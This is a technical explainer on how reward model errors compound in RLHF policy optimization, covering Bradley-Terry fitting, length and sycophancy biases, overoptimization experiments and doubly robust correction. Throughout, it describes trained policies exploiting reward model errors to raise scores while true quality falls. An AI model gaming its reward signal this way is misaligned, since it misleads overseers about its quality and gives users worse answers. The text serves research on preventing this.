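# Keeping reward model errors from compounding in policy optimization

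## What is a reward model, and what happens when it is wrong?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgments and then train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way. The score stands in for human judgment because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or read every response that a language model produces during training. But annotators can compare tens of thousands of pairs of responses, and a model fitted to those comparisons can score the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000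 to train the language model against it.

Developers now run RLHF alongside other kinds of training. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, so developers don't need a reward model. They still use reward models for qualities that software can't check this way, such as tone and helpfulness. Some developers use both methods. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined reasoning problems that have checkable answers with reward models for general preferences.

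### The two stages

The model in training is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a language model that can already follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version of the pipeline. The reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. Each record in the dataset $D$ holds a prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows a scoring model to pick instead of a human.

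A choice between two responses is not yet a score. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first response to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

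When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of three points gives it 95%. The curve $\sigma$, called the link function, turns the difference in reward into this probability. Other curves would also work. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this one follows if labellers perceive each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Few people defend the model as a description of how labellers think. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "deliberately minimal" and a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

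To fit the reward model $r_\phi$, the developer usually takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ until the observed choices are as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward model is fit by logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the fit, so the data cannot determine that constant. This is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The reward error is the model's score minus the true reward, $r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$, and only the part that varies between responses to the same prompt does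 damage.

In the second stage the developer freezes the reward model and looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

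If the policy could take any shape at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

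The closed form is still useful because it shows how much a reward error changes the optimal policy. Take two equally good responses that the reference policy writes equally often, and suppose the reward model overrates one of them by half a point. The optimal policy picks the overrated response 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The error multiplies the odds of picking that response by $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$, so a small error in the first stage can have a large effect in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes the same point, though its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here. The objective treats the estimate $r_\phi$ as if it were the true reward, which statisticians call a plug-in method.

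Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed form for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving a loss that fits the policy directly to the human choices, with no separate reward model. The reward formula now depends on the reference policy, which developers do not always know, because a public dataset may hold responses from one or more other language models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one when Bradley-Terry holds. The bound for PPO-type methods contains a term proportional to the reward error, while the bound for DPO-type methods instead contains a term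 proportional to the error in the reference policy. DPO also inherits any errors in the labels, since it learns from the same ones a reward model would.

### Four sources of reward error

The most familiar source of reward model error is a shortage of labels. Suppose labellers prefer one response to another 55% of the time. A majority vote needs about 270 independent labels to pick that response 95% of the time, and the number roughly quadruples each time the reward gap halves. Developers do not collect hundreds of votes per pair, so a reward model has to generalize from some pairs to others, and it will get some of them wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that inattention increases the number of labels needed at the same rate. If labellers notice half as much of the difference between two responses, identifying the better one takes about four times as many labels.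 This kind of error shrinks as developers collect more data.

More data does not fix the errors caused by a wrong model of human choice. Xing constructs a case with three responses whose true rewards put A first, B second and C last. Labellers easily see the difference between B and C but find A's merits hard to see. For example, they might prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, even with unlimited labels. This happens because the fit matches each response's total wins, and B's 40% and 88% add up to more than A's 60% and 60%. An even split between two responses can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way labellers failed to notice, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small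 gap in reward.

It is less clear how often this causes problems in practice. Xing looked for it in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. If a single scale of quality explained the votes, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A would appear only by chance. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% from noise alone, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence against an exact single scale, but weak evidence of harm, because the best single scale lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote and because pooling votes from many people and prompts can create cycles without any inattention.

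Labels can also be systematically wrong, and then the formula may fit them perfectly. If labelers all prefer familiar formats, for example, that preference is added to the reward, as Xing points out, so no check of the model's fit would reveal it. Length is the most commonly suspected source of such bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer response was the chosen one in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This is weak evidence of bias, since longer answers are sometimes better. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's test of a reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets correct answers against incorrect ones in plainer and more elaborate styles. The reward model picked the correct answer 88% of the time when it was the more elaborate of the two, but only 42% of the time when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

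Reward models may also favour agreement with the user over accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which the user states a false belief and generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. They attribute this to raters favouring agreement, a preference that the reward model would learn even with infinite data. The experiment does not establish that cause, because a reward model that fails to detect the false belief would produce a similar pattern.

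The fourth source is distance from the training data. A reward model learns only the distinctions that its pairs contain. Those depend on where the rejected responses came from, which *From Approximation to Emergence* says can be the same policy, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator, or human writers. On a response unlike any of these, the score is unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary reward model returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so an unreliable score looks like any other. The second stage tends to produce such responses, because it changes what the language model writes in whatever direction raises the score, even when the quality is poor. More labels of the old kind are of limited help because the reward model lacks labels on the new responses.

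### Making the second stage less sensitive

Much research goes into making reward models more accurate, but some error will always remain. Researchers can therefore also ask whether policy optimization can be designed to be less sensitive to that error. Statisticians have worked on the same problem in causal inference. To estimate the effect of a medical treatment from records of ordinary practice, they first estimate other quantities, such as how likely each patient was to receive the treatment. They have found ways to combine these estimates so that small errors in the first step have little effect on the final estimate.

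They call such an answer "debiased", a term that can mislead people who read about reward models. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), an early statement of the method, bias is a systematic error in the final estimate caused by how the first step was done. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes regularization bias, which arises because flexible learning methods deliberately smooth or shrink what they estimate, from overfitting bias, which can arise when the same data are used for both steps. Debiasing in this sense corrects a two-stage calculation and involves no view about what people ought to prefer.

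Much of the machine-learning literature uses the word differently, to mean removing a reward model's bias towards length, formatting or flattery. In its survey of the field, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, then discards the length part before training the policy. Wang and colleagues instead reweight the training pairs. This raised their reward model's accuracy by 14 points where style favoured the wrong answer, and lowered it by 14 points where style favoured the right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push the policy towards another, most likely from length to flattery or a confident tone.

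An estimate can be debiased in the statistical sense and still contain all of the labellers' own biases. If labellers like long answers, a statistically debiased estimate of what they prefer will reproduce that preference more accurately than a plug-in estimate would.

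## How does a reward error grow when a policy is trained on it?

Write $d(x,y)$ for the reward error. Because $e^{(r^*+d)/\beta} = e^{r^*/\beta}\cdot e^{d/\beta}$, the error multiplies a response's unnormalized probability in the closed-form solution by $e^{d/\beta}$. Call the policy that the true reward would produce the ideal policy, $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$, and the one that the estimated reward produces $\hat\pi$. Normalizing gives

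$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{d(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ideal}}}\big[e^{d(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

The effect of a reward error depends on its size relative to $\beta$. An error equal to $\beta$ multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7, and an error three times as large multiplies it by about 20.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace this effect back to the labels. In their example, the share of labellers who prefer one response to another rises from 50% to 53%, which widens the fitted reward gap from 0 to about 0.12. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, this turns even odds between the two responses into odds of 3.3 to 1.

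### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third 1.5 instead of 0.

| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the third response, $e^{1.5/\beta}$ | 20.1 | 2.1 |
| Probability of the third response, ideal policy | 0.11 | 0.27 |
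| Probability of the third response, trained policy | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| True value of the ideal policy | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| True value of the trained policy | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Value of the trained policy according to the reward model | 1.32 | 1.01 |

The strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what a good reward model could achieve, because the ideal policy is worth only 0.45 at $\beta = 2$. With this reward model, the strong penalty is still the better choice. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ makes the policy worse than the untrained reference policy, which is worth 0.33.

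The example also shows overoptimization. As $\beta$ decreases from a very high value, the trained policy's true value rises from 0.33 to about 0.35 near $\beta = 2$. It falls back to 0.33 by $\beta = 1$ and keeps falling after that, while the reward model's estimate rises throughout.

Whether true reward rises at first depends on which responses the reward model scores wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes this exactly for a small set of outputs. When the reward model overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. When the largest overestimate is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

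### Why upward errors matter most

In the three-response example, the average reward error is 0.5 over the reference policy's responses and 1.06 over those of the policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$. Policy optimization raises the probability of any high-scoring response, whether the response is good or the reward model is wrong. So even if a reward model's errors average zero over the labelled data, their average over the trained policy's responses will usually be positive. Errors that lower a score make the response rarer, so the policy can lose a good answer, but other good answers can often take its place.

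A simple model shows how much of an apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. For each extra point of score, the expected true reward rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response that scores four points above average is really only about two points better on average. This explains why a policy improves less than its score suggests, but not why its true reward would fall, because in this model a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and his co-authors did see true reward fall, and they conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or some other effect is involved. The noise in the three-response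 example does have a different distribution, since its one error is larger than any real difference in quality. Errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the labelled data.

Some training algorithms make a single bad score more influential. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8.0 and a long, heavily formatted answer 20.0, which pulls the group's average up to 9.0. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good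 one gets −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely.

### The loss on the penalized objective is second-order

So far the measure of damage has been true reward, without the KL penalty. Write $J_\beta(\pi)$ for the true reward minus the penalty, which is what RLHF would maximize with a perfect reward model. On this objective small reward errors do much less harm. Solving the closed form for $r^*$ and substituting it into $J_\beta$ gives an exact expression for the loss:

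$$J_\beta(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ideal}}) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{2\beta}.$$

The approximation holds for small errors, with the variance taken over the ideal policy's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Halving every error cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is because the ideal policy maximizes $J_\beta$, and the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small change to the policy barely lowers it. Debiasing methods are designed to achieve this kind of insensitivity, which the plug-in method already has here.

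For small errors, the change in true reward is roughly proportional to the error, while the fall in the penalized objective is roughly proportional to its square. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, an error of 0.1 on the third response lowers true reward by 0.018 and the penalized objective by only 0.0011. Halving the error to 0.05 roughly halves the fall in true reward, to 0.009, and cuts the fall in the penalized objective to about a quarter, 0.00025. The ideal policy gives up some true reward to stay close to the reference policy, so it doesn't maximize true reward, and a small error can change true reward to first order. The change is roughly $\operatorname{Cov}(r^*, d)/\beta$, with the covariance taken over the ideal policy's responses. It can be positive, for instance when the reward model overrates the best response. In this example, a smaller KL penalty offsets most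 of the lost reward because the error happens to push the policy towards the reference.

The quadratic approximation fails once errors are large relative to $\beta$. With the original error of 1.5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact loss on the penalized objective is 0.50, but the approximation gives 0.21. The approximation is too low because it uses the variance under the ideal policy, which picks the overrated response 11% of the time, while the trained policy picks it 71% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, the error is smaller than $\beta$, and the approximation gives 0.11, close to the exact loss of 0.13.

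Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use this to work out how many labels a developer needs. (A contextual bandit is a problem with one decision per situation, here one response per prompt.) They bound the loss by $1/\beta$ times the variance of the reward error under a policy partway between the ideal and the trained one. The average squared error of a fitted reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ labels, so the loss does too. Getting the loss below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels, where earlier analyses gave $1/\epsilon^2$, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

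The theorem requires that the true reward be among the functions the reward model can represent, and that the reference policy cover the possible responses well. The developer must also collect labels in two rounds, first on the reference policy's responses and then on those of an intermediate policy. The first round needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\beta^2$ to bring every error below $\beta$. With preference labels, the number needed in each round also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) relaxes the coverage condition and achieves the $1/\epsilon$ rate when the data cover only the ideal policy's responses.

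Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure regret in true reward alone, ignoring how close the policy stays to the reference policy. With $n$ labels, their bounds shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many labels. They also argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, because it lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. They propose a stronger penalty that caps the factor at about $1 + R/\beta$.

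Their bound for that method helps explain why the two rates differ. One term is proportional to $\beta$ and measures the reward lost to the penalty. Another is proportional to $1/(\beta n)$ and measures the second-order damage from reward errors. A developer who wants the highest true reward should relax the penalty as labels accumulate. The best balance sets $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so both terms shrink at that rate. The faster rate applies only when $\beta$ stays fixed.

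How much small reward errors matter depends on why the developer penalizes distance from the reference policy. If staying close to that policy is valuable in itself, say because it preserves fluency and variety, then the penalized objective is the right measure and the plug-in method handles small errors well. If the penalty only guards against reward errors, true reward is the better measure, and small errors have a first-order effect on it.

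### Measured overoptimization

Collecting human judgments throughout training is expensive, so experiments usually replace the humans. Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized against a small model and checked the results with the gold one. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the small model scores highest.

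In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $k$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = k\,(a - b\,k), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = k\,(a - b\log k),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. They chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

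DPO-type methods have the same problem, even though they don't fit a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as the standard and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results for these methods well.

Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and applied either best-of-$n$ or the closed-form reweighting to them. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going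 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of that many normally distributed rewards grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with $\log M$. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), while $\sqrt{M}$ fits much worse (0.803). They also didn't train any policies, so the result doesn't include any effects of reinforcement learning.

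More recent experiments with actual training show large declines in the scores given by a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using a cheap language model as the judge to grade answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger language model graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't produce this pattern, but one that changes with the policy could.

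*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even faster decline in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of GRPO training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but in a comparison before and after training on 320 questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, which suggests that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy. However, that figure may be an average per token, which would make it hard to compare with other experiments.

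One possible remedy is to collect new labels on the trained policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, for most methods, eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimization remained and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting each time from the original policy worked best. When they continued from the latest policy instead, overoptimization carried over between rounds, and badly overoptimized policies didn't recover.

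Updating a reward model with fresh labels doesn't always prevent overoptimization for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores led to overoptimization within 200 training steps in every round, even after each update had corrected it. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted overoptimization better.

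Most of these experiments treat a stronger model's scores as the true reward. If the two models share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the experiment won't detect the resulting harm, and real overoptimization may be worse than measured.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy isn't enough. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by comparing the scores of responses it already tends to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when their order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores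 over the starting policy's responses.

One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with five reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. It also tested an artificial reward model that kept the gold model's ranking but gave responses scores that were closer together. This model had perfect accuracy but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an ordinary reward model even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, which was built to make the point.

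The result is about speed, and with longer training the less accurate reward models reached their limit sooner and the gold reward could start to fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such trade-off because it uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Other studies have found mixed results on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its accuracy scores predict best-of-$n$ results well, but that RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained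 more than 60%. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was only 0.37, but the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken the correlation.

Accuracy can mislead partly because it ignores the size of errors, while the factor $e^{d/\beta}$ depends on it exponentially. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 equally common responses correctly, except for one bad response that it scores a full point above all the others. It still ranks at least 99.8% of the pairs correctly. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives that response more than 95% of the time.

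## How does orthogonal estimation limit the effect of first-stage errors?

In the three-response example, the reward model gives the policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ an estimated value of 1.32, but the true value is only 0.26. Detecting this gap requires information from outside the reward model, which human labels on some of the same responses provide. Orthogonal estimation uses these labels to measure the reward model's errors on the responses that matter for the policy, then corrects the policy's estimated value for those errors.

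The theory is easiest to follow when each label $r$ rates one response directly and equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero. Comparisons between two responses need a modified correction. The labelled responses come from the reference policy, and the developer wants to know the true value $V(\pi)$ of a fixed policy $\pi$.

### The correction term

The plug-in estimate averages the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses:

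$$V_{\text{plug-in}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

Its error is $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[d(x,y)]$, the average reward error over the policy's responses. Drawing more responses doesn't reduce this error, because the reward model makes the same errors on the new ones.

Labels on the policy's responses would show the error directly, but the developer only has labels on the reference policy's responses. Importance weights make up for the difference. If the policy gives a response twice as often as the reference policy does, its weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, and each label on it counts double. The correction is the weighted average of the residuals, where a residual is the observed label minus the predicted reward:

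$$V_{\text{DR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,(r - r_\phi(x,y))\big].$$

In the example, the policy gives the third response 71% of the time and the reference policy gives it 33% of the time, so the response's weight is 2.1. Its labels average 0 while the reward model predicts 1.5, so its average residual is −1.5. A third of all labels are on this response, and the residuals on the other two average zero, so the correction is −1.06. Adding this to the reward model's estimate of 1.32 gives 0.26, the true value.

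This corrects the estimate and leaves the policy as bad as it was. The developer does learn, however, that training made the policy worse.

The correction adds sampling noise. Even with noiseless labels, the corrected estimate in the example would have a standard error of 0.15 with 100 labels and 0.015 with 10,000. The noise is much worse when the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the effect for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt. If the data source gives that response with probability $p$, the weighting adds variance proportional to $(1-p)/p$ times the squared reward error. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 2 when $p$ is one third and 99 when $p$ is 0.01.

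Statisticians developed the correction to handle missing data. When some people don't reply to a survey, an analyst can give more weight to replies from the kinds of people who seldom answer, or predict the missing answers from age, sex and income. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao combined the two methods in 1994, and Dudík and colleagues trace the form of the estimator to a 1976 paper. In medicine, the missing data are the outcomes patients would have had under the treatment they didn't get, and in training from human feedback, they are the labels on responses nobody rated.

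### Why the remaining bias is a product

So far the developer has known the reference probabilities exactly. With a public dataset, the developer may have to estimate them. Call the estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Responses still appear in the data with their true probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the weights now divide by $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the expected correction becomes

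$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\big(r^*(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y)\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,d\right].$$

Adding the plug-in estimate's error, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[d]$, and averaging over prompts gives the bias that remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[d\,\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\right].$$

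The bias is the reward error times the relative error in the reference probabilities, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero if either error is zero everywhere. Statisticians call an estimator with this property doubly robust. Dudík and colleagues derived the formula without assuming that either model is correct.

If the developer estimates the third response's reference probability as 0.40 instead of 0.33, the remaining bias is $0.71 \times 1.5 \times (1 - 0.33/0.40)$, or about 0.18, compared with 1.06 for the plug-in estimate. Halving the reward error alone would reduce the bias to 0.09, while halving the reference probability error as well would reduce it to 0.05, roughly a quarter of its original size.

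Importance weighting alone, which averages $w\,r$ and ignores the reward model, can be better than a doubly robust estimate. Dudík and colleagues point out that it is the special case of a doubly robust estimate in which the predicted reward is zero everywhere, so its bias has the same form, with the true reward in place of the reward error. In the example, zero is a better guess for the third response than 1.5. If the developer estimates the other two probabilities as 0.30 each, importance weighting gives 0.29, an error of 0.03. The correction therefore works best with a reward model that is at least roughly right.

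Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they revealed whether one randomly chosen label was right and hid the rest, and they repeated this 500 times. Their linear prediction model fitted poorly, so the plug-in estimates had a large bias. The importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates had essentially no bias, because they knew the probability of choosing each label. The doubly robust estimate also varied less than the importance-weighted one.

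### Neyman orthogonality and double robustness

The product formula means that small errors in the reward model and the reference probabilities have no first-order effect on the estimated value. To see this, move the predicted reward away from the truth by $t\,a(x,y)$ and the reference probability by $t\,b(x,y)$. The bias becomes

$$t^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{a\,b}{\pi_{\text{ref}} + t\,b}\right],$$

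which has zero slope at $t=0$. The slope is also zero when only one of the two estimates moves. With the right weights, a higher predicted reward raises the plug-in part and lowers the correction by the same amount. With the right reward model, a change in the weights only rescales residuals that average zero.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, define this property in general. Let $\theta_0$ be the target and $\eta_0$ the true nuisance, and let $\psi(W;\theta,\eta)$ be a function of the data $W$, called a score, whose expectation is zero at $(\theta_0,\eta_0)$. The score is Neyman orthogonal if

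$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(W;\theta_0,\eta_0 + t(\eta-\eta_0))\big]\Big|_{t=0} = 0$$

for every $\eta$ that the first stage might plausibly produce. Here the target is $V(\pi)$, the nuisance consists of the reward function and the reference probabilities, and the score is each record's contribution to the corrected estimate minus $\theta$. The property takes its name from Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1959. The plug-in estimate lacks it, since its error changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[a]$. Importance weighting alone lacks it too, as Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021), in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, note, because errors in the probabilities have a first-order effect.

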